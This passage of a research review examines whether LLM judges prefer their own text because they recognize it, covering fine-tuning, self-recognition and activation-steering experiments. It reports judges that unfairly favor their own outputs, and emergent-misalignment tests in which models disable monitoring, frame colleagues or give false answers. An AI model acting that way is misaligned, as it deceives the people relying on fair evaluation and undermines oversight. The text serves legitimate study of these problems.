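For GPT-3.5, the controls add to the evidence against this explanation. After one copy was trained on vowels in XSUM, position decided only 6 percent of its preferences on that dataset, down from 58 percent. Its self-preference score hardly changed, from 0.582 to 0.598, because the pairs that position no longer decided were split between its own summary and the other author's. It chose its own summary in both orders for 57 percent of all pairs and the other author's for 37 percent. Position decided about as few preferences for the copy with full authorship training on XSUM, but that copy chose its own summary in nearly all the other pairs.

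Greater confidence also cannot explain why GPT-3.5 preferred other authors' summaries on CNN/DailyMail before authorship training and its own afterward. The training must have given weight to features of the text that previously had no effect on GPT-3.5's judgments or counted against its own summaries.

So if there is a common cause in GPT-3.5, it is a cue the model learned to use during training and then applied to both questions, not just a general increase in confidence. Roytburg and colleagues, who later repeated the summarization experiment among others, suspect that untrained judges have the opposite problem and may choose their own text more or less at random when unsure. Familiarity and a general judgment of quality could also be common causes, and the control tasks test neither.

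### What happens when the questions look different

If the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference in the pairwise tests depends partly on the similarity of the two prompts, it should weaken when the prompts are less alike. The single-summary tests, which pair a yes/no question with a rating, give some idea of whether it does.

In these tests against human summaries on XSUM, the control model with much better recognition had the weaker preference. Untrained GPT-3.5 scored 0.581 for recognition and 0.528 for preference. Vowel training on CNN/DailyMail raised recognition to 0.742 but preference only to 0.578. Readability training on the same dataset left recognition almost unchanged at 0.576 and raised preference to 0.623. The difference between a yes/no question and a rating scale can't explain this, because it might shrink one set of scores relative to the other but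 would not reverse the order of the two models.

This counts against the view that anything that changes recognition also changes preference, but it is only one comparison with one kind of author.

The same tests show whether training changed how the judge rated other authors' texts. An individual preference score s implies that the judge rated its own summaries roughly s / (1 − s) times as high as the alternative. By this calculation, GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's XSUM summaries about 1.1 times as high as the human ones before training, and about 2.7 times as high after full authorship training on XSUM. GPT-3.5 wrote neither set of summaries, so this is a large change in a judgment that a purely self-directed bias would not affect.

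A defender of the causal hypothesis could reply that the trained judge misidentified GPT-4's summaries as its own. The single-summary test on XSUM gives this some support. The judge was barely more likely to label a summary as its own when it had written it than when GPT-4 had, although its training labels had marked GPT-4's summaries as someone else's work. But in that case the judge had largely learned to tell machine-written summaries from human ones, and its preference for the machine-written ones is hard to call self-preference.

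Panickssery and colleagues could have tested for this kind of side effect directly. They trained judges on unrelated tasks, but they did not report how the judges trained on authorship performed on those tasks, or which of two summaries by other authors those judges preferred in a pairwise test. They also published no error bars. In the checklist for the NeurIPS version, they wrote that they were still looking for an appropriate significance test and would include one in the final version, but the published tables have none.

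### The test for reverse causation

Panickssery and colleagues also considered reverse causation, in which a model might recognize its summaries because they are objectively better. Preferring them would then not be a sign of favoritism. To check this, they had the fine-tuned models write new summaries and asked LLM judges to compare them with the original models' summaries.

Some of the fine-tuned models wrote much worse than before, and the researchers excluded these runs. In the remaining runs, training generally did not make the models better writers. The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly in favor of the old ones, and the score exceeded 0.51 in only 22 percent of judge-dataset combinations.

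This test rules out one way the result could be false, in which training improves a model's summaries and the model comes to prefer them on merit. But the main experiment had already ruled that out by using summaries from before the training. The test also doesn't show whether the original summaries deserved the preference they got.

A more serious possibility is that models identify the answer they prefer as their own, as Davidson and colleagues suspected of the models they tested. When asked to identify their own answers, those models favored one another's answers in an order that resembled public leaderboards of model ability, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. Limiting answer length did not remove the pattern.

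Training on authorship labels does not exclude this, even though the researchers changed recognition first and measured preference second, because the training rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. A judge that already identifies the summary it rates highest as its own could learn to answer the authorship question correctly by rating its own summaries higher. Its recognition score would then rise because its preference had changed. Comparing summaries from before and after training cannot detect this, because the judge's preferences would change without any change in its writing.

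In the single-summary comparison with GPT-4, full training on CNN/DailyMail improved GPT-3.5's recognition but not its ratings of its own summaries. This is some evidence against the idea that the judge infers authorship from its ratings, because higher ratings can't explain the improved recognition in this comparison. For human summaries, recognition and ratings both rose, so the direction of causation remains open. A more direct test would train a judge on preference alone, with labels that always favor its own summary, and check whether its recognition score rises as much.

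### Correlations across individual pairs

Panickssery and colleagues measured correlations within a single judge using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares two news articles at a time, each with a pair of summaries. If the judge is more confident about recognizing its own summary for one article than for the other, and also more confident about preferring it there, the two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of article pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

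| Authorship training | GPT-3.5, XSUM | GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | Llama 2, XSUM | Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 XSUM examples | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 XSUM examples | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 500 XSUM articles | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 10 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
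| 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

All the correlations are positive, and the researchers write that the correlation "does not change meaningfully as self-recognition ability increases". That seems inconsistent with the table. After full training on XSUM, τ for GPT-3.5 on that dataset rose from 0.41 to 0.74, which means agreement rose from about 70 percent of comparisons to 87 percent. For Llama 2, τ fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

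The statement is closer to true for some of the trained copies individually. When the training set grew from two XSUM examples to 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.631 to 0.896, but τ rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. Most of the increase in τ came with the first two examples, which may have done little more than make the model treat two similar prompts in a similar way.

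Even a high τ would not show that the judge prefers a summary because it recognizes the summary as its own. In the worked example, suppose the strength of the cue varies between pairs of summaries. The recognition and preference scores both rise when the cue is stronger, so the two rankings agree perfectly and τ is 1, even though recognition and preference have no causal link. Real differences in quality would have a similar effect if the judge tends to claim good summaries as its own. Since τ depends only on the order of the scores, it is the same whether the cue is weak or strong overall.

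A low τ is also poor evidence against the claim. GPT-3.5 had its highest scores on CNN/DailyMail after full training on that dataset. It both recognized and preferred its own summary in more than nine pairs out of ten, yet its τ was only 0.42. When nearly every score is close to 1, the ranking depends on tiny differences in confidence, which can disagree even though the choices almost never do.

Testing whether recognizing a text makes a judge prefer it requires changing whether the judge recognizes that text. Panickssery and colleagues suggested paraphrasing a model's summaries to disguise their author. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) later took this approach, replacing words with synonyms.

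## Do later studies support the fine-tuning result?

The 2024 result depends almost entirely on one model, GPT-3.5, judging news summaries. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the experiment with the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. They trained each model to identify its own text and then measured which texts it preferred. GPT-OSS and Qwen shifted toward preferring their own text on every main measure, while Llama's results were mixed.

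### A second fine-tuning experiment

The training texts came from four kinds of task: summaries of how-to articles, ordinary chatbot requests, questions on sensitive topics, and programming problems. Each kind of task had only 100 training prompts, but the models went through the examples 20 times. Some copies of the models learned from pairs of texts and others from single texts. St. Amand and colleagues also varied where the texts appeared, either quoting them in the user's message or placing them in the conversation as if the model had just written them.

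They then tested the copies in formats that were not used in training, including questions about quality that did not mention authorship. These are the average changes after training on the chatbot requests for tests that quoted the texts in the user's message.

| Model | Recognition, pairs | Preference, pairs | Recognition, single texts | Preference, single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.07 | +0.31 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
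| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | +0.56 | +0.47 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

All six preference figures rose, which supports the basic finding from 2024. But the changes in preference don't match the changes in recognition well. With pairs, Llama's preference rose far more than its recognition, and with single texts, GPT-OSS's preference rose while its recognition got slightly worse. Part of the mismatch may come from how the figures were averaged, because the recognition figures leave out the copy trained on the format being tested, while the preference figures include every copy.

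The pairwise questions about authorship and quality were also nearly identical in wording, as they were in 2024, so a model could again have learned one answer and applied it to both. AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark of 805 instructions, is a harder test because the judge must rank its own answer among those of all the other models. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts had smaller effects, 0.14 and 0.37 places respectively. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, which St. Amand and colleagues think may be noise or a small model's difficulty with ranking.

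A habit of answering "1" or "2" can't move a text up a ranking, so in GPT-OSS and Qwen the training must have changed which texts the judge puts near the top. It is unclear whether the judges put their own texts there unfairly, because St. Amand and colleagues did not check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate than the old ones and did not control for the length or correctness of the answers.

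### Training a judge to claim another model's text

In the most informative part of the experiment, St. Amand and colleagues trained judges on false authorship labels. GPT-OSS 20B learned to label Qwen's text as its own, and Qwen learned to do the same with text from the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers reasoned that if preference follows perceived authorship, it should shift to the model whose text the judge now labels as its own. They expected no such shift if training only makes the judge better at telling styles apart.

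In both cases, preference shifted toward the claimed model. On AlpacaEval, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher.

This is stronger evidence against several of the common causes than anything in the 2024 experiment. If training had only made the judges more confident, or strengthened an existing preference for familiar prose, we would not expect it to make them favor whichever model the labels named.

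However, it does not exclude the simpler possibility that GPT-OSS learned to pick text with Qwen's features whenever it compares answers, regardless of who wrote them. That would produce the same rankings as learning that such text is its own and favoring it for that reason. An experimenter could test this by training another copy on the same pairs and the same correct answers but with a neutral question, such as which text belongs to "group A". If that copy also ranked Qwen's answers higher, the word "your" in the original question would be irrelevant. St. Amand and colleagues report no such run, nor any control task like the length and vowel tasks of 2024.

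The pattern of results on AlpacaEval fits either account. The effects were largest when the training looked most like the ranking task, with several texts side by side in the user's message. A learned habit of selection and an improved ability to recognize text would both transfer best to a similar task.

### What else does authorship training change?

Both fine-tuning experiments measured little besides recognition and preference. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did not measure preference or judging, but it shows that authorship training can have effects beyond recognition and preference.

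The researchers first trained three models, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, on narrow data of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, including risky financial advice, bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art. They then trained these models on 2,000 pairs of news summaries to pick their own summary over one by Claude. They trained other copies on 2,000 correct financial answers, correct medical answers, or questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging four tests, which covered false answers, harmful opinions, and willingness to disable monitoring or frame a colleague.

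In GPT-4.1, training on unpopular tastes raised the misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. All four remedies lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. Authorship training improved the results about as much as corrected medical advice did, even though none of the tests involved identifying who wrote a text.

Tagade and colleagues suggest that the repair works by restoring abilities that the harmful training had damaged. They tested this on Qwen with a word-counting task. Training on word counts reduced misalignment in the two cases where the harmful training had made the model worse at counting words, but had no effect in the one case where the harmful training had improved its counting.

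A general effect of this kind is a manageable problem for the claim that recognition causes preference, because control tasks can detect whether any further training would change a judge's preferences. Results from these tasks in 2024 showed that general side effects could not explain GPT-3.5's large rise. A side effect specific to authorship training would be harder to detect, because training on length or vowels would not reproduce it.

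Tagade and colleagues found some possible examples of such effects. The clearest appeared when they reversed the order and gave the benign training before the harmful training, to see whether it would protect the model. In GPT-4.1, authorship training was the only kind that lowered all four measures of misalignment. Training on correct financial or medical answers left the model more willing to give false answers than no protective training did. Training on MMLU questions made it less willing to give false answers but more likely to disrupt monitoring. In Qwen, the financial and medical answers increased the overall misalignment that risky financial advice later caused, while authorship training reduced it. In Seed-OSS, however, correct medical answers protected better against risky financial advice than authorship training did.

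Authorship training was also the weakest of the four remedies for Qwen, and the GPT-4.1 copy repaired with it still gave more false answers (0.25) than the copies given other remedies (0.12 to 0.15). It also worked less well on a copy of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code. Unlike most of the damaged models, that copy still answered consistently and correctly when the researchers asked it who it was.

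Tagade and colleagues also trained Qwen and Seed-OSS on the same authorship question with the correct answer assigned at random. This increased misalignment, whether it came before or after the harmful training. They have no scores for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected the resulting models. They conclude that losing a stable sense of identity plays a causal role in misalignment. But random answers to any question might do similar harm, and training on random answers about summary length would help test this. Either way, random labels are not the neutral treatment they were assumed to be when used as a control in 2024.

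It is unclear how much of this applies to judges. The models in these experiments received authorship training before or after other training that damages models in many ways, and authorship training may have less effect on a model without that damage. Still, the study makes it unsafe to assume that authorship training changes only recognition.

The study by Tagade and colleagues also includes part of a test that the 2024 experiment lacked. In almost every case, the harmful training reduced self-recognition to about chance, although it had nothing to do with authorship. If recognition causes self-preference, those models should also have lost some of their preference for their own text, but the study did not measure that preference. A drop would not have proved the hypothesis, since the training changed much else about the models, but an intact preference would have counted against it.

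### Can untrained models recognize their own text?

Results from fine-tuned judges can explain the bias of ordinary judges only if ordinary judges can recognize their own writing. Two studies, each of ten models, found that the models could not do this consistently.

Davidson and colleagues tested self-recognition with security questions, like those a bank might use to check a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it tell itself from other models. All ten models then answered a sample of these questions without knowing their purpose. Each model tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker.

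On some questions, a few models were right more than 90 percent of the time, usually because their answers had a distinctive opening or refusal. Llama 3 70B, for instance, often compliments the user. Among short answers without these features, accuracy ranged from 37 percent for Command R+ to 67 percent for Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4 at 52 percent. No question produced high accuracy for more than five of the models, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

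A model that couldn't recognize its own work would score about 50 percent on a choice between two answers, so lack of ability doesn't easily explain an accuracy of 37 percent. The low score fits the suspicion that models pick the answer they rate highest, because weaker models would then reject their own work. Davidson and colleagues think their results may differ from the 2024 results because the earlier experiment used few models and a single task with short, structured outputs.

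Bai and colleagues collected 200 texts from each of ten models, half about 100 words long and half about 500, and showed them to the models one at a time. When the models were asked whether they had written a text, their average accuracy was 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. A model that always said no would score 90 percent, because only a tenth of the texts were its own. When the models had to choose the author from a list of ten, they were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Telling them in advance which models had written the texts hardly helped.

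These results rule out reliable recognition, but they are weaker evidence against a slight ability. Take a hypothetical judge that says yes to 30 percent of its own texts and 10 percent of everyone else's. It is three times as likely to claim a text if it wrote it, yet its accuracy is

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.84

which is below the 90 percent of a judge that always says no. Bai and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines the share of its own texts a model claims with the share of its claims that are right. Every model scored below 0.30. The hypothetical judge would score 0.27.

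A model's answer to a yes/no question about authorship also depends on how readily it claims a text. GPT-5 almost never claimed one, and one of its reasoning traces included the statement that claiming authorship without certainty would be a bad idea. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to recognize themselves, to avoid any appearance of self-consciousness.

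### Why the studies disagree

St. Amand and colleagues argue that the studies conflict mainly because they test self-recognition in different ways. They tested 21 untrained models and found that the same model could do well or badly depending on the format and the kind of text. Models were generally more accurate with pairs of texts than with single texts. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text when choosing from the list, so its accuracy there doesn't show whether it can tell its own texts from others. St. Amand and colleagues instead showed it single texts and told it that half were its own. Its estimated accuracy was 60 percent when the other texts came from authors with equal general ability.

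That estimate comes from a regression that tries to separate recognition from judgments of quality. As a measure of ability, the researchers used Elo scores from Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. For pairs of texts quoted in the user's message, the fitted line is

accuracy ≈ 0.60 + 0.15 × (judge's Elo − other author's Elo) / 100

An average judge would therefore identify its own text about 75 percent of the time against an author rated 100 points lower, but only 45 percent of the time against one rated 100 points higher. So judges often seem to claim the better text as their own. But even against an equally rated author, 21 of 23 judges had an estimated accuracy above 50 percent, and for 17 of them the whole 95 percent interval was above 50 percent. Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 72 percent, while DeepSeek 3.1 was close to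 chance.

St. Amand and colleagues take the remaining accuracy as a sign that some models can recognize their own text. This does not settle the causal question, because self-preference could produce the same accuracy. Human voters rate two models with equal Elo scores as equally good, but each model may still prefer its own style. If a judge identifies whichever text it prefers as its own, a self-preferring judge will appear to recognize itself even when quality is equal. The pairwise data are consistent with this, since how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in its recognition accuracy, depending on the kind of text.

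Correlations within untrained judges have the same weakness. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reports a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. A judge that still rates its wrong answer as correct may choose it for that reason alone, both when asked which answer is better and when asked which one it wrote.

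Familiarity, another possible common cause, doesn't seem to account for all of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the judge, judges still wrongly passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as other models' failing code. On medical answers, the ratio was only 1.03.

### From trained judges to ordinary ones

In the clearest cases, training seems to have created self-recognition rather than improved it. In the table for the newer models, Qwen's pairwise recognition rose by 0.56 on average, so it must have started at 0.44 or lower, since accuracy cannot exceed 1. Its preference for its own text rose by 0.47, so before training it chose its own text in at most 53 percent of pairs. GPT-3.5 had likewise shown little recognition and no consistent self-preference before its training in 2024. Both experiments created a bias in a judge that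 had almost none, so they don't show what produces self-preference in a judge that was already biased.

Bai and colleagues go further and argue that recognition is probably not the main reason for self-preference, because models mostly lack it. They suspect that judges respond to stylistic patterns familiar from training. This may well be right for many judges, but their tests are not the best support for it, because they showed models one text at a time. Self-preference is strongest when a judge compares two texts, and St. Amand and colleagues also found the most recognition in that format. A judge that can't identify a single text as its own might still detect which of two texts is more like its own.

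Judges also sometimes show little bias for recognition to explain. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, found no own-model preference in his re-analysis. He calculates that it had a 97 percent chance of detecting a preference of five percentage points. However, all the models in the re-analysis date from 2024 or earlier.

The trained judges could become more representative with time. St. Amand and colleagues report that the effects of authorship training carried over to formats and subjects not covered in the training, and they suggest that models might also acquire the ability incidentally through training on related tasks. If so, a developer could produce a self-favoring judge without using authorship labels. This is still a conjecture, because they trained their models directly on authorship and did not test whether ordinary training has the same effect.

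## Can a model's judgment of authorship be changed from inside?

Steering gives experimenters finer control than fine-tuning. They can reverse the steering, vary its strength, or apply it to only one of two texts. In principle, this allows a much narrower test of how recognition affects preference.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) describes how to build the vector that makes Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open chat model, claim or deny that it wrote a text. The study covers only recognition, but later attempts to steer preference depend on the same methods.

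### How a steering vector works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At each layer, the list for one token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as politeness may correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

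To find such a direction, researchers collect examples with and without the property, record the activations h at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without the property)

Details that vary in the same way within both groups, such as the topic, tend to cancel out. But v contains everything that differs on average between the two groups, so an authorship vector can also pick up an assistant's tone. *As a Language Model* (2026) used this method to find a direction for the voice chatbots use when they say they are only a language model.

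Researchers usually scale v to a length of 1, written v̂, and then intervene in one of two ways:

steering: h → h + αv̂

projecting out: h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses it. The product h · v̂ measures how far the activation extends along the direction. In a hypothetical model with two dimensions, let h be (3, 4) and v̂ be (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and projecting out v̂ gives (0, 4).

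α means little by itself, because activations can be much larger in some layers and models than in others. *From Stories to Features* (2026) therefore multiplies α by the average length of the activations at each layer. Without a correction like this, steering with α = 4 may be far stronger in one experiment than in another.

Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activations can change its answer, and projecting that direction out tests whether the model's answer without steering depends on it. Finding information in the activations is not enough to show either. *Line of Sight* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on activations often find features that play no causal role in the model.

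In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read short news summaries. Given one of the model's own summaries and one by a human, the classifier would rank them correctly about 99 percent of the time. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked the closely related Llama3-8b-Instruct whether it had written similar summaries, it gave its own the higher probability in only 61 percent of comparisons. The activations of such models apparently contain far more information about authorship than appears in their answers.

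### What could Llama 3 recognize?

Before looking for a vector, Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the chat model could recognize its own writing. They used four datasets: the two news datasets from the 2024 fine-tuning experiment, a set of summaries and answers based on Wikipedia articles (Dolly), and a set in which the model continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act (SAD). Each had 1,000 texts or slightly more.

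When shown pairs of texts, the model could tell its own text from human text in all four datasets, and from other models' text in all but SAD. Much of this ability came from using length as a cue. On the news datasets and SAD, the model's texts were typically 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the human ones.

When the researchers then cut all the texts to the same number of characters, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its text from human text, though usually less accurately than before. Its accuracy improved on the Dolly dataset, where the human texts had been longer and their length had misled the model.

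The ability that survived was mainly that of telling a chat model's prose from a human's. Ackerman and Panickssery regard this as compatible with true self-recognition, since similar post-training probably makes chat models write alike. But this ability is of little use to a judge comparing two chat models. Because the model could mainly distinguish its prose from a human's, the researchers built the vector from comparisons with human text, so the vector may represent the prose of chat models in general.

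The single-text tests were harder. When the prompts included the source article and the writing instructions, the chat model's accuracy against human text was 57.2 percent on CNN/DailyMail, 61.0 percent on XSUM, 52.3 percent on Dolly and 65.8 percent on SAD. The Dolly result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Without that context, accuracy fell to 40.6 percent on the one-sentence XSUM summaries, which is below chance, but barely changed on the longer SAD texts, at 65.6 percent.

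Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the base model, Llama 3 8B before its training as a chat assistant. It scored at or near chance both on single texts (48.5 to 50.3 percent) and on pairs of equal length. It did worse on uncut news summaries than on trimmed ones, partly because it was more likely to attribute longer texts to someone else, even though its own were longer.

The researchers conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own output looks like. The contrast with the base model supports this, but not conclusively. The base model had no training in answering questions as an assistant, so it may have failed because of the test's format rather than a lack of relevant knowledge.

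### Building the authorship vector

The researchers began with 734 pairs of model-written and human-written texts that the chat model had confidently and correctly identified. They asked the model about each text again, this time with two options, A and B, worded in several ways (for example, "Me" and "Someone else"), and varied which letter stood for the model. It answered about 68 percent of these prompts correctly.

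The researchers kept the 290 pairs for which the model identified both texts correctly. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for the model's own texts to get a vector. The most promising vector came from the last token before the answer.

To keep the vector from representing just a word in the answer, the researchers also prompted the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and either words such as "I" and "my" or words such as "he" and "someone". They computed the activation differences between these outputs and removed the corresponding part of the authorship vector.

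Because the researchers selected only correct answers, the model claimed the text it had written in all 290 pairs. The vector could therefore represent signs of authorship in the text, the decision to claim a text, or some of each, and this cleaning can't remove that ambiguity. The researchers could apply the vector either at the end of the prompt, where the model settles on an answer, or to the text itself, which helps to separate these possibilities.

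### Three interventions

Steering at the end of the prompt almost completely determined whether the model claimed a text as its own, regardless of who had written it. Strengths of about 3 to 6 at layers 14 to 16, near the middle of the model, made it claim essentially every text, and reversing the sign made it deny every text. The vector also worked on a new dataset of questions and answers from Quora.

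Steering also changed longer replies. When shown a news report about election lawsuits, the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written it, while the steered model claimed to have written it. The steered model would also claim to be Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot.

This kind of steering controls a model's claims of authorship without improving its ability to detect authorship. If steering also changed a judge's preference, the change would follow from the judge's belief or statement about authorship.

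Projecting the layer-16 vector out of the final token reduced authorship claims from about 50 percent to under 30 percent on three datasets, which shows that the model's ordinary answers depend partly on the vector. But the reduction again applied whether or not the model had written the text, so the vector may mainly affect how readily the model claims authorship. Removing it had no effect on the base model, or on the chat model beyond layer 16, by which point the decision was apparently complete.

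The third intervention, which the researchers call coloring, is the most relevant to LLM judges. They added the layer-16 vector to every token of a text except the last, at every layer. This made the model more likely to claim it wrote the text, and subtracting the vector made it less likely. In the pairwise test, coloring could make the model switch its answer about which of two texts it had written. The model answers that test with a text's label, so a general tendency to answer "me" can't explain the switch.

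However, the model did almost as well without the vector at the text tokens. When the researchers projected it out of the texts, the probability of the correct answer fell in 52.9 to 58.1 percent of trials, depending on the test and dataset. If removal had no systematic effect, we would expect about 50 percent. The lowest figure, for pairs of SAD texts, was not statistically significant. So although adding the vector to a text is enough to change the model's judgment, the model mostly uses other information when it judges an unaltered text. Ackerman and Panickssery expected this, since a vector made from a few hundred short texts is unlikely to capture every sign of a writing style.

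### Did steering change anything else?

The researchers tested the vector on an unrelated task, in which the model gave a yes-or-no kind of answer about people's names. At layer 16, positive steering had no effect, while negative steering had a modest effect when it was strong enough. A second unrelated task gave similar results. Projecting the vector out affected neither task.

Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the negative direction represents "not self" rather than "other", and so overlaps with negation in general. This is plausible. If so, a judge steered away from claiming a text might also become more negative about other things. Positive steering or projecting out the direction would therefore be safer in a test of preference.

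In a series of single prompts in their appendix, the vector still pulled the model toward the letter A under positive steering and B under negative steering, even though the researchers had tried to remove this influence. They asked the model for the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B. At a strength of 4, within the range that worked best for authorship, positive steering made the model choose V, the wrong answer. When they swapped the options, negative steering made it choose V.

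Steering biased the model toward a letter less strongly than toward claiming authorship. When "The author is myself" was option B, positive steering made the model choose B. It also made the model claim authorship when the options were the words "Mine" and "Someone else's". So the letter bias doesn't explain the main result, but it could easily distort a small effect on a judge that answers with a label.

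Ackerman and Panickssery also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would have helped. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment with stronger controls of this kind. The experimenter forced Claude Opus 4.1 to give an arbitrary word as its answer, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. In tests on 50 pairs of sentences and words, it did so less often if the experimenter had added the word's activation pattern while the model read the preceding sentence. Adding an unrelated word's pattern, or adding the right pattern after the forced answer, had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that a specific internal signal can make a model treat words as its own, though the experiment tested an answer the model had just given rather than the finished texts that an LLM judge sees.

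### What does the vector represent?

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the texts that extended furthest along the vector in each direction. The texts at the positive end were cheerful and conversational, including reassurance for someone who feels out of control and a friendly chat about buying things at Chanel. Those at the negative end were unpleasant or technical, including an angry commenter telling others to stop replying and a dense passage on computing research. The researchers note that the two groups resemble what post-training teaches a chat model to produce and to avoid, respectively.

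The vector is a poor tool for isolating authorship because it may also track quality. Post-training rewards text that people rate highly, so a direction that separates the model's prose from human prose may also separate text the model treats as good from text it treats as bad. Some of the broken output under very strong steering is consistent with this. When the researchers asked which AI assistant was best and steered at a strength of 16, the model eventually kept repeating "I am good". They also saw "good" in nonsense answers to the question about Roman numerals and concluded that the word seemed to be part of what the vector represents.

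Coloring a text might therefore make it look more like the model's own writing, or just better. If the model attributes the better of two texts to itself, either effect would change its answer about authorship. The difference matters for self-preference because a vector that makes text look better would raise preference even if recognition had no effect on it. Ackerman and Panickssery did not measure whether the judge's preferences changed, so we can't tell from their experiments which explanation is right, or whether changing recognition affects preference at all.

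The signal's development across layers suggests that it begins as a response to style. Text tokens activated the vectors most strongly in layers 4 to 6, even without a question about authorship, and this also happened in the base model. Activation at the final token became closely correlated with the authorship answer only in the chat model, where the correlation rose sharply between layers 14 and 16. The researchers interpret this as perceptual information about the text turning into a decision about the self.

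For the text tokens, the relationship with the answer was much weaker. On SAD, the correlation between how strongly the model's own texts activated the layer-16 vector and how likely the model was to claim them was only 0.108, which explains about 1 percent of the variation. Style may well influence the decision, but most of the variation must have other causes.

### Is it just familiarity?

Another possibility is that the model detects familiarity. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the perplexity of the texts to Llama 3 and compared it with the model's pairwise answers about authorship. Llama 3's own texts had lower perplexity than the human ones in 54 percent of pairs on XSUM, 64 percent on Dolly, 80 percent on CNN/DailyMail and 99 percent on SAD. Always choosing the text with lower perplexity would therefore have identified the model's own text in almost every SAD pair.

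Llama 3's authorship answers did not appear to depend on perplexity. Across all the datasets and alternative authors, the correlation between relative perplexity and its answers was never above 0.16. When the alternative text was written by humans, the correlation was between −0.04 and 0.06. This is evidence against a simple common cause, where low perplexity makes a judge both claim a text and prefer it. Perplexity could still affect preference without affecting authorship answers.

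A text's perplexity depends on the context that precedes it. For the news summaries in the experiment by Ardoin and colleagues, perplexity separated Llama 3.1 8B's text from human text almost perfectly when calculated with the original prompt, but was no better than guessing without it. So a weak correlation with one measure of familiarity doesn't rule out other measures.

### Steering along entropy

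Recent work has looked at a related quantity, the entropy of a model's predictions. Perplexity depends on how likely the model considered the tokens that the author actually used. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens, before it sees which one comes next:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when two possible tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 nats when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

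*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) steered the authorship judgments of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along a direction tied to entropy. The model read 20 of its own summaries and 20 by humans, and answered "Me" or "Someone else" for each. Without steering, the average probability of "Me" was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones, and its accuracy was 90 percent.

To find the direction, G. grouped activations by how uncertain the model would be one token later and took the main direction along which the groups differed. The experiment added this direction at layers 0 to 28 of the model's 80, with strengths from −4 to 4, and varied which tokens received it. These are the effects on the probability of "Me" at strong settings.

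| Tokens steered | Toward low entropy | Toward high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 0.99 for own and human summaries | About 0.05 for own and human summaries |
| Only those before the summary | Human summaries rise to 0.71; own change little | Claims generally fall |
| Only those in the summary | Own summaries fall to about 0.06; human ones stay low | Own summaries fall to about 0.06; human ones stay low |

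The effect of steering before the summary is surprising because Llama processes text from left to right, so the activations on those earlier tokens can't contain any information about the summary. Steering there must change the state in which the model reads the summary or makes its decision, rather than add a sign of authorship to the text. It also worsened recognition, shrinking the gap between the model's own summaries and human ones from 0.69 to roughly 0.14.

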